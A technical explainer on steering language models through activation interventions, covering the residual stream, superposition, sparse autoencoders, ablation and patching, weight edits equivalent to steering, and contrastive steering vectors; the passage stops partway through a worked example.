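# Steering language models by intervening on their internal pathways, and the limits of doing so

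## How a transformer carries information, and where it can be changed

Activation intervention means changing what a language model does by altering the numbers inside it while it runs. A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. A chatbot produces its replies by running such a network repeatedly, adding one word or piece of a word each time. The network computes many intermediate values, called activations, between taking in the text and assigning the probabilities, and a researcher with access to the model's internals can overwrite them during a run. Some researchers do this to control a model's tone, honesty or readiness to refuse, and they usually call it steering. Others do it to explain the model's behavior, because if changing a value changes the answer, that value probably contributed to the answer.

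*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) traces steering to early image generators, in which moving an internal vector along a straight line could change a face's expression, and to the "sentiment neuron" of 2017, a single unit whose value could be fixed to make generated text lean towards a chosen sentiment. Researchers still disagree about how closely steering can produce the intended change, in the intended amount, without changing anything else. It is also unclear how much a successful intervention proves about the way the model normally works. Both questions depend on the internal structure of the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

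### From a prompt to a prediction

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here each of the five words can count as one token. The model looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each layer then updates the vector at each position by adding to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

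*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the residual stream to a shared memory. At the first layer, the stream at each token holds little more than that token's identity, and at the last layer it holds a prediction of the next token. In the prompt "The capital of France is", the vector at "is" starts with no information about France but has to favour "Paris" by the end, so that information must reach it from an earlier token.

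Attention heads do this work. Every layer has an attention block made of several heads that run in parallel. For the position it is updating, a head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from each position up to and including the current one, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then copies over a weighted mixture of what stands at those positions. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the output of a head at position $i$ is

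$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position receives, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices that fix which part of $x_j$ the head copies and in what form it arrives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that the two halves of this job are separable: one set of matrices governs where a head takes information from, another governs what it takes. A head whose query at "is" matches the key at "France" would carry part of the France vector to the end of the prompt. The condition $j \le i$ means that nothing travels backwards. An edit made at "France" can change what happens at "is", but never what happens at "capital".

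After the attention block comes the MLP block, which handles each position on its own. Its hidden units are the MLP neurons. Each neuron multiplies the incoming vector by its input weights, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and so arrives at a single number $n_u$, its activation. It then adds a fixed vector $w_u$, scaled by that number:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u w_u$$

A common interpretation, which Ferrando and colleagues adopt, treats a neuron as a memory lookup, where the input weights detect a pattern and the output vector is the result. For example, a neuron that fires at "France" might add a vector that makes "Paris" more likely later on, although real models spread such facts over many components.

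After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

### The residual stream as a sum

Since every component adds its output to the stream, the final vector at the last position $n$ is a plain sum:

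$$x_n^{\text{final}} = x_n^{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{head}_n + \sum_{\text{layers}} \text{MLP}_n$$

Multiplying by $W_U$ distributes over the sum, so we can calculate how much each head and each MLP block added directly to the score of "Paris". The embedding also has its own term, a direct path from input to output that skips every layer. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this path helps to capture common word pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". But transformers rescale the vector to a standard size before each block and again before the unembedding, so this split into contributions holds only if we treat that scale as a constant.

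The same sum explains how one added vector can affect many later components. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Elhage and colleagues observed that what one component adds stays in the stream unless a later one removes it. They saw hints that some neurons and heads do this by adding the negative of what they receive. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream at "France" in the tenth layer, every later head and neuron at that position receives an input that contains $v$, and any later position that attends to "France" can receive a transformed copy of it.

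Reach is not the same as predictability, though. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, objects to the habit of calling the stream "linear" and leaving it there. Let $c_j$ be what layer $j$ would normally have added and $c'_j$ what it adds once its input has changed. If $v$ goes in after layer $q$, the stream at a later layer $\ell$ becomes

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + v + \sum_{j=q+1}^{\ell} \left(c'_j - c_j\right)$$

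The vector $v$ itself arrives intact, but the sum after it is hard to predict because the neurons' nonlinear function, the rescaling and the attention weights all respond to $v$ in ways that no simple formula gives. Doubling $v$ need not double those responses. The note recommends judging additive methods by their results and no longer citing the architecture in their favour. This seems right, because the architecture guarantees that an added vector will have downstream effects but not which effects.

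Expanding the sum further splits the output into pathways, which are chains of components from the embedding to the unembedding. A simplified model with two layers of one attention head each, and with the attention weights held fixed, has four pathways: straight from the embedding to the unembedding, through the first head alone, through the second alone, and through the first and then the second. Each further layer of this kind doubles the number of pathways, so a full-sized model has far more than anyone could list.

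### Directions and superposition

To add a vector one has to choose it, and the usual choice rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept as a direction in its activation space. A direction is a unit vector $r$; the dot product $h \cdot r$ measures how far an activation $h$ points along it. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the hypothesis as

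$$h = \sum_c \beta_c r_c + \epsilon$$

with one direction $r_c$ and one amount $\beta_c$ for each concept considered, and a remainder $\epsilon$. On this picture, strengthening a concept means raising its $\beta_c$.

The classic evidence that models represent concepts as directions comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) adds an argument based on how neural networks compute. Most of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which can extract the amount along a direction in one step, while a more complicated encoding would take several layers to decode. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) cites work that found exceptions, such as days of the week and months of the year, which are arranged in circles that a single direction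 cannot represent. Whether directions add and scale as steering requires is a separate question.

The hypothesis also doesn't specify which directions matter. The individual coordinates of the residual stream aren't special, because one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. MLP neurons are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately and a rotation would change the result. Neurons in language models are often polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, even though this difference gives some reason to hope that each would represent only one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

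The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in tiny networks trained to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. Given five features and two dimensions, a network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three when all five were active most of the time. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored extra ones at angles to each other. This overlap causes interference. If five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and an activation of 1 along one direction also registers as about 0.31 along each neighbour. A nonlinear function with a small negative offset can filter out these false readings if few features are active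 at once. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for enormous numbers of directions that are almost at right angles, so each overlap can be much smaller than on the circle. Elhage and colleagues said they were unsure how far their results carry over to real models. If they do, steering along one concept's direction also changes the readings along neighbouring directions, and stronger steering changes them more.

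Superposition probably doesn't fully explain why neurons respond to several features either. Bricken and colleagues consider one neuron that either fires or stays silent, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss drops to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favors the neuron that responds to two features, even though those features never occur together.

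### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along overlapping directions that match no neuron, researchers need a tool to find them. The most widely used is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that they train on a model's recorded activations. It has two layers. The encoder computes a value $f_i$ for each of a large number of features, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from those values. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, define them as

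$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_i$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the $b$ terms are learned offsets, and the decoder vector $W^{\text{dec}}_i$ gives the direction of feature $i$. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\text{dec}}_i \rVert$$

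Training looks for a dictionary of directions that rebuilds each activation as closely as possible while using as few entries as possible, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between these two goals. The penalty includes the length of each decoder vector because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every decoder vector to compensate.

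The dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues split the activations of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% uncaptured. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

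The training objective does not measure meaning or the model's eventual output. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that a good reconstruction does not show that the SAE has found the structure the model uses. The method of enforcing sparsity also matters. The penalty above makes feature values too small, so newer designs instead learn a threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) or keep only the $K$ largest values (TopK). In one synthetic test cited in the survey, with 128 known features, a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them with $K$ at 20 and 23.4% with $K$ at 50. A real language model's true features are unknown, so the label on an SAE feature ("Golden Gate Bridge", say) is a hypothesis based on the texts that activate it.

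### Prompts, weights and activations

Suppose someone wants the model to answer "Rome" to the prompt about France. They could change the prompt, for instance by adding a sentence that sets up a fictional world. They could fine-tune the model on examples until its weights produce the new answer, and the change would persist in every later conversation. Or they could leave the prompt and weights alone and add a vector to the residual stream at "France" while the model runs. The old behaviour returns once they stop adding the vector.

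Ostermann and colleagues compare the three approaches on criteria such as resource use, reliability and reversibility. Full fine-tuning requires substantial resources and can damage unrelated abilities. Prompting requires almost none but is sensitive to wording and to the order of examples. They describe steering as local and reversible. The edit is local in that it changes a few vectors in one place, but the sum above shows why its effects may spread.

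Steering is also similar to prompting. A prompt adds vectors for later positions to attend to, while steering changes existing vectors, and both affect the rest of the text through attention. Zhu and Zhu proved that, for a single head at a single layer with everything else held fixed, changing one existing token's vector can exactly reproduce the output that an extra prompt token would produce. The proof requires that some change to the vector can affect how much attention the token receives without affecting what the head copies from it. The match is exact for a family of attending vectors, and outside that family the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. They leave open whether a whole model can be matched in this way.

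### Where to intervene

The residual stream is the most common place to intervene. It is available at every layer, and one vector added there can influence all later computation. But *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that the edit can disturb many downstream computations at once, which limits how specific it can be.

A researcher can make a narrower change by editing the output of one attention head before it is added to the residual stream. Heads move information between positions, and there are few enough of them to test one by one. But a head's output is a whole vector, and Mueller and colleagues warn that almost every head has several roles. A single neuron is a smaller target because its activation is one number, which is easy to silence or raise, and researchers could in principle test every neuron. A common objection is polysemanticity, the tendency of one neuron to respond to several unrelated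 things, but researchers disagree about how serious a problem this is.

Features, and directions in general, could let researchers control one concept at a time. But the model contains no list of them, and there are infinitely many directions. Finding a useful one requires an extra tool, such as an SAE or a trained classifier, and errors in the tool carry over into the intervention.

The most selective target is the link between two components. Because the stream is a sum, one can subtract an early head's contribution from the input of a single later head and leave it in place for all the others. In the example, this would test whether the later head depends on what the earlier one brought over from "France", while the rest of the model still receives that information. Elhage and colleagues showed that one can also gauge such a link from the weights alone, by multiplying the output matrix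 of the earlier component by the input matrix of the later one. Both methods are hard to apply exhaustively because a model with a thousand heads has roughly half a million pairs of heads, and neurons add many more links.

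## The basic interventions and what clean control would require

Researchers change activations with a handful of basic operations, whose names are easy to confuse because several of the operations give identical results on some inputs. A three-dimensional example helps to distinguish them. Suppose the residual stream at one token is $h = (2, 1, 0)$ and the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ encodes formality. The reading along $v$ is the dot product $v \cdot h = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. A second direction, $u = (0, 1, 0)$, encodes politeness and has a reading of 1. The two directions overlap, with $v \cdot u = 0.8$. Two arbitrary directions in a real model would overlap far less, but a large overlap makes the consequences easy to see.

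Suppose also that one attention head wrote $a = (1, 1, 0)$ into this stream, while the embedding and all other components wrote the remaining $(1, 0, 0)$. Averaged over many texts, the head writes $\bar a = (0.5, 1, 0)$, and on one particular other prompt it writes $a' = (-0.5, 1, 0)$. The basic operations then give these results:

| Operation | Formula | New vector | Reading along $v$ | Reading along $u$ |
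|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $h$ | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Zero ablation of the head | $h - a$ | (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mean ablation of the head | $h - a + \bar a$ | (1.5, 1, 0) | 1.7 | 1 |
| Patching the head | $h - a + a'$ | (0.5, 1, 0) | 1.1 | 1 |
| Projecting out $v$ | $h - (v \cdot h)v$ | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | −0.6 |
| Adding $3v$ | $h + 3v$ | (3.8, 3.4, 0) | 5 | 3.4 |
| Clamping $v$ to 5 | $h + (5 - v \cdot h)v$ | (3.8, 3.4, 0) | 5 | 3.4 |

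One formula measures the effect of any of them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of practical uses of interpretability, write it as

$$\Delta F(o) = F(\text{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

where $o$ is the internal value, $\tilde{o}$ is its replacement and $F$ is a number computed from the output, such as the logit of one token. The "do" comes from the statistics of causation. It marks that the researcher sets the value from outside instead of waiting for an input that happens to produce it.

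### Removing a component's contribution

Zero ablation sets $\tilde{o}$ to zero, so later layers receive the stream as if the head had written nothing. If the model then gets the answer wrong, something in the head's output mattered, but it is hard to tell what. The head in the example writes 1 along the second coordinate for every input, so this constant carries no information about the prompt, but later layers may still depend on it. Zero ablation removes the constant, and the reading for politeness drops to 0. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the difference between the head's output on this input and its average output.

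In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. Zero ablation also tends to give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score chatbot replies, treats this problem as inherent to the method. Mean ablation reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the average of many activations may not resemble any single one of them.

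A milder operation multiplies the component's output by a factor. A factor of 0 is zero ablation, 1 changes nothing, and 2 doubles the output.

### Changing the amount along a direction

Ablating a head removes everything that head wrote, whereas projecting out a direction $v$ removes what any component wrote along $v$ and leaves the perpendicular part of the stream unchanged. The formula $h - (v \cdot h)v$ subtracts exactly the amount present, so the reading along $v$ becomes zero on every input. Later layers can write along $v$ again, so keeping the reading at zero requires repeating the projection after each of them. In the example, the projection also turns the politeness reading negative.

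Adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ raises the reading along $v$ by the steering strength $\alpha$, since $v$ has length 1. With $\alpha = 3$, the reading for formality goes from 2 to 5. The reading for politeness also rises, by $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$, even though the intervention targets only formality. In general, adding $\alpha v$ changes the reading along any other direction $u$ by $\alpha (v \cdot u)$. This side effect comes from the geometry alone, before any later layer responds.

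Clamping fixes the reading at a chosen value $c$:

$$h + (c - v \cdot h)\,v$$

For $h$, clamping to 5 and adding $3v$ give the same result. They give different results for a second input, $h_2 = (1, 3, 2)$, whose reading along $v$ is 3. Adding $3v$ raises the reading to 6, while clamping adds only $2v$ to reach 5. On an input with a reading of 7, clamping would subtract $2v$. Clamping is therefore addition with a strength that depends on the input, and projecting out is clamping to zero.

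After the addition, $h_2$ is still one unit higher than $h$ along the direction, so later layers can still use information about which text was originally more formal. After clamping, both have a value of 5, and the difference is gone from that direction. People can use clamping to set a concept to a fixed level, or addition to increase it from its original level.

Clamping a sparse autoencoder feature works in nearly the same way. Setting the feature's value $f_i$ to $c$ changes the reconstructed activation by $(c - f_i)$ times the feature's decoder vector. But the encoder computes $f_i$ with its own weights, which may differ from the decoder vector, so running the encoder again on the edited activation may not return $c$.

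### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run of the same model on another input, rather than with zero, the mean or a steering vector. To find out how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a researcher runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and replaces one activation at a time with its saved counterpart. If a replacement moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation at that point carried information about the landmark.

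The choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that comparing the Colosseum sentence with an Italian version would locate where the model tracks the language, while comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would locate where it selects which fact to recall. The experiment cannot detect processing that is the same for both prompts. For example, a component that registers only that the answer should be a place would show no effect in the comparison of landmarks, however much the model depends on it.

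Patching can run in two directions. Call the Colosseum prompt clean and the Louvre prompt corrupted. Restoring, which the literature calls denoising, copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether "Rome" comes back. Corrupting, or noising, copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether "Rome" disappears. With $L$ as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", the share of the behaviour that a patch restores is

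$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $L$ is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 1 after the patch, the patch has restored half of the difference between the two prompts. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) score whole sets of components on this scale and note that the result can exceed 1, because a logit difference has no upper limit. They also use a soft version of patching, in which a component keeps a fraction of its own value and takes the rest from the other run. Because the fraction can vary smoothly, they can search for the important components by gradient descent.

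### Necessity, sufficiency and mediation

Corrupting an activation tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small circuit to show that the two tests can give opposite results. Suppose component C produces the right answer only if it receives correct signals from both A and B. Corrupting A alone breaks the answer, so A is necessary, but restoring A alone doesn't bring the answer back because B is still wrong. Now suppose C needs only one correct signal. Restoring A alone brings the answer back, but corrupting A alone does no harm because B still supplies a correct signal. A researcher who only corrupted A and B one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

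Ablation has the same limitation, because it also removes something from a working run. If ablating a component does no harm, the component may do nothing, or another may compensate for it.

It is also easy to read too much into sufficiency. In another invented circuit, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron fires on the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean activation is enough to bring "Prize" back, but that activation comes from a run in which the head was intact, so it already includes the head's contribution. Corrupting components instead identifies the head, the neuron and both embeddings.

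Adding a vector shows a weaker kind of sufficiency. If adding $v$ makes the text more formal, then an activation with extra $v$ is enough to produce formality, but the model may never produce formality that way on its own. Projecting $v$ out tests necessity, meaning whether formal text depends on $v$. Even both results together can mislead us about how the model works.

Neither kind of patching shows how a component's effect reaches the output. Suppose component A affects the output, and so does component B, which lies between A and the output. A might act only through B, in which case B mediates the effect. Or A might act on the output directly while B receives A's signal and boosts or dampens it. In both cases, corrupting either component changes the output.

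Path patching can tell these cases apart because it changes only what one component passes to another. If A wrote $a$ on this prompt and $a'$ on the other, path patching from A to B gives B the input

$$h_B - a + a'$$

where $h_B$ is the stream that B would normally read, and every other component continues to receive the original. Patching the direct path from A to the output, with B held at its original value, changes nothing if B mediates the whole effect. It changes the answer if A also has a direct connection. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, restoring the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron brings the answer back. To leave the answer intact while corrupting everything else, one must spare three paths, because the link from the head to the neuron also has to stay clean.

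Patching components individually takes one run of the model per component. But as Arora and colleagues observe, the components' effects do not simply add up, so a full account would require a run for every possible set of components, which is more than a million runs for just twenty heads. Researchers therefore often rank components first with an approximation that takes less compute, multiplying the gradient of the output with respect to an activation by the planned change in that activation, and then patch only the top candidates.

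### When a weight edit is the same as steering

Some edits to a model's weights are exactly equivalent to steering its activations. Researchers disagreed publicly about one edit in November 2026. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked GPT-6 Astra, a large model from OpenAI, to make the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. The small model tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of its weights, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues described this as a language model "natively" editing weights. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, replied that the edit was activation steering along a fixed direction, with a strength linear in the model's current activations.

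The algebra, which Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, sets out in detail, is short. In matrix form, an MLP block's output is $Wn$, where $n$ lists the neuron activations and column $w_j$ of $W$ is neuron $j$'s output vector. Astra first computed a direction $v$ by contrasting looping text with productive text. It then changed the columns of selected neurons in two layers:

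$$w_j \;\to\; w_j - \alpha\,(v \cdot w_j)\,v$$

Every column moves by some multiple of the same vector. If $s_j$ is that multiple, equal to $-\alpha (v \cdot w_j)$ for edited neurons and zero for the others, the change to the whole matrix is $v s^\top$, and the block now adds

$$(W + v s^\top)\,n = Wn + (s \cdot n)\,v$$

The last term is a steering vector with strength $s \cdot n$, a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. The equality is exact on every input. With $\alpha = 1$ and every neuron included, the edit removes the component along $v$ from the block's output. Astra's final version used $\alpha = 6$ on 64 neurons in each of the two layers. A neuron that wrote 1 unit along the looping direction before the edit now writes −5, so the more the model activates those neurons, the more strongly the edit pushes it away from looping.

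An intervention can also have a constant strength. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, fine-tuned only the small number of weights with the largest gradients in the same Qwen model. The changes concentrated on one nearly constant channel in each of the first three layers. If a channel always has a value of about $k$, then adding $\Delta$ to the weights that multiply it adds about $k\Delta$ to their output every time. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those channels.

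A change to an output matrix equals steering along one direction when every column moves along the same vector. If the columns move along a hundred independent vectors, the edit steers along a hundred directions, each with its own input-dependent strength, and calling it steering explains little. Changing one neuron's input weights alters only when and how strongly it fires, so the block's output still moves along that neuron's single output vector. The same change to many neurons moves the output along many vectors. Changes to the matrices that direct attention do not reduce to a fixed direction, because they alter which positions a head attends to, and what it copies from them depends on the text. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a method that takes advantage of weight edits not being limited to a fixed activation direction. It fine-tunes one copy of a model towards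 a behaviour and another towards its opposite, subtracts the second set of weight changes from the first, and adds the difference to the model. The resulting direction lies in the space of weights, and the paper reports that it often generalises further than activation steering.

Wang and colleagues are right about what Astra's edit does, but that doesn't settle whether Astra found it by reasoning about the weights. The method they reconstruct (contrasting texts, a difference of averages, a choice of layers) is familiar from the steering literature. They also made the edit more effective by keeping the direction and training the weights $s$ that set the strength.

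### Five tests of clean control

Astra's edit clearly works, but it is harder to tell whether it gives clean control. For clean control, an intervention must produce the intended effect in proportion to its strength and across contexts, keep the text fluent, and change nothing unrelated. An intervention can meet any one of these requirements and still fail another.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the effect on a one-word answer by the logit difference between the intended word and its rival, rather than by probability. The same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. But a patch that simply damages the model also improves the logit difference, because it lowers the logit of the word the model had favoured. Checking the two logits separately exposes this. For longer texts, researchers count how often the behaviour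 appears. They need a control, since any disturbance of the stream might have some effect. In Astra's trials on training problems, a random direction gave 12.5% accuracy, against about 9% for the unedited model. The looping direction gave 33% when Astra only removed it from both layers.

Dose response means that a stronger intervention produces a proportionately larger change. In the three-dimensional example, the reading along $v$ rises by exactly $\alpha$ by definition, so the test has to measure behaviour across a range of strengths. When Astra edited every neuron in the two layers, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 to 3 took accuracy from 33% to 43% to 48%, so the second increase raised accuracy less than the first. Syed's fixed edit scored 46.7% at half strength and about 45.6% at full strength with the longest token budget, so half the dose did at least as well. Changing the strength can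 also change which behaviour appears. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. A researcher who tested it at only one strength would have missed at least three of them.

Showing that an intervention is general requires testing it on prompts and tasks that played no part in choosing it, and the spread of results matters as much as the average. Astra's edit does well by this standard. According to Barry's figures, it also raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 13.8% to 67.1%, and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 21.0% to 62.3%. On Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, Astra could not find an edit that helped much. This suggests that the edit controls looping and that better mathematics is a consequence.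 The edit therefore passes the test of generality as a way to stop loops, but would fail it as a way to increase mathematical ability.

Specificity is the hardest to establish, since one can never measure everything that ought to stay the same. Common measures are scores on unrelated benchmarks, readings along other features, and the KL divergence, which compares the model's full distribution over next words before and after the change. Barry wrote specificity directly into the design of an edit. The aim was to find the smallest weights $s$ that satisfy

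$$s \cdot n_t \le -\delta \ \text{ on looping tokens}, \qquad |s \cdot n_t| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ on productive tokens}$$

so that the steering is at least $\delta$ strong where the model loops and almost absent elsewhere. The resulting edit changed about an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored about the same on MATH-500 (51.7% against 50.9%). But no choice of $s$ met all the constraints, and Barry had to allow violations at a penalty. Some productive tokens get pushed as well.

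One could instead protect a particular concept by steering at right angles to it. In the example, adding $(5, 0, 0)$ to $h$ raises formality from 2 to 5 and leaves politeness at 1, but the added vector has length 5, whereas $3v$ had length 3. Each additional concept to protect leaves fewer directions to steer in, and if a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, no vector except zero can be at right angles to all of them. Steering at right angles to a concept also doesn't protect it completely, because transformers rescale the stream before each block. Clamping $h_2$ to 5 leaves its third coordinate at 2 but makes the vector longer, so after division by the vector's length that coordinate is 0.37 instead of 0.53.

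Longer vectors can also make the text less fluent. Adding $3v$ more than doubles the length of $h$, from 2.2 to 5.1, and later layers may never have received such an input in training. Researchers check the text for repetition and grammar, often with another language model as judge, or compute its perplexity, a measure of how improbable it is under a second model. Perplexity alone can miss a loop, since a sentence that has already appeared ten times is easy to predict. For a reasoning model, the share of answers that never finish is a cruder but more useful measure. Astra's edit reduced that share from 93.0% to 33.1% on MATH-500, so a third of the answers still ran out of tokens.

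## Steering vectors estimated from contrasting examples

Astra found its looping direction by comparing a model's activations on looping text with its activations on productive text. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a physics paper about steering a network that generates particle-collision data, describes the difference of means as the most common way to build a steering vector for a language model. The method needs no training, and a few hundred short texts are often enough.

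### From pairs of texts to a vector

Suppose a researcher wants to make a model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. The researcher first writes pairs of texts in which a user states a mistaken view. The two texts in each pair are the same except that the assistant corrects the user in one and agrees in the other. The researcher runs the model on both and records the residual stream at one layer, usually at the last token, because attention can bring information there from the whole text. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the recording of the agreeing text from that of the correcting text, then averages the differences over all pairs to get the vector. While the model writes a reply, the researcher adds the vector at the same layer to every position after the prompt.

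Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, an audit of the method, express these steps in formulas. With $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ for the two texts of pair $i$, and $\alpha$ for the steering strength,

$$d_i = h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-), \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad v = \frac{\bar d}{\lVert \bar d \rVert}, \qquad h'_t = h_t + \alpha v$$

The subtraction removes what the two texts share, such as the subject of the question, and the averaging shrinks differences that vary at random from pair to pair. Any other consistent difference between the two sets of texts remains in the vector. For example, if the corrections are always longer than the agreements, the vector will partly encode length.

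In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced a simple version called activation addition, which could work from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The same year, Kenneth Li and colleagues found the attention heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones, and shifted those outputs towards truth while the model answered. In 2024, Nina Rimsky and colleagues averaged over many pairs and called the method contrastive activation addition, which has become the standard version. The names overlap in practice. For example, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) uses "activation addition", "contrastive activation addition" and "DiffMean" for the same method.

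### Choosing the layer and the strength

No rule determines in advance which layer to add the vector to. An early layer may not have computed the concept yet, while a vector added at a late layer leaves few later components to respond to it. Researchers therefore tend to try many layers and keep the best, or choose one near the middle. The right layer can differ between behaviours even within one model. Luo and colleagues selected layers by how consistent the example pairs were, before testing any behaviour. In Qwen3-14B, they chose layer 20 for continuing English text in French and layer 28 for making text less toxic.

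The strength matters at least as much. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried strengths from 1 to 20 on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Expression of the target trait rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined. The coherence of the text and its relevance to the question fell from the start and approached zero at the highest strengths. A few formatting traits were exceptions and kept improving as the strength rose. Vectors built from more examples also tolerated higher strengths, at least for the persona of a vegan advocate, on which Bas and Novak tested this.

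Picking the strength that gives the best score on the target behaviour makes it hard to compare vectors, because one may simply have received a larger dose. Luo and colleagues instead set the strength without looking at the behaviour. For each vector they searched for the $\alpha$ that shifted the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts by a KL divergence of about 0.1. For small edits this divergence is approximately

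$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\, v^\top F v$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to a small movement in each direction. Doubling the strength therefore roughly quadruples the disturbance, and two vectors of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts.

### When the differences agree and when they cancel

Averaging works well only if the pairs differ in similar ways. Suppose that the stream has two dimensions, and that the first encodes contradicting the user while the second encodes formality. The researcher has two pairs, with differences

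$$d_1 = (3, 1), \qquad d_2 = (3, -1)$$

In both pairs, the correcting text contradicts the user more, but it is slightly more formal in one pair and slightly less formal in the other. The mean difference is $(3, 0)$, so formality cancels and the vector encodes only the intended behaviour.

Now suppose that the first dimension encodes saying "no" instead. One user believes a false claim, so the correction says "no". The other user denies a true claim, so the correction says "yes". Both corrections happen to be slightly more formal than the texts that agree. The differences are

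$$d_1 = (3, 1), \qquad d_2 = (-3, 1)$$

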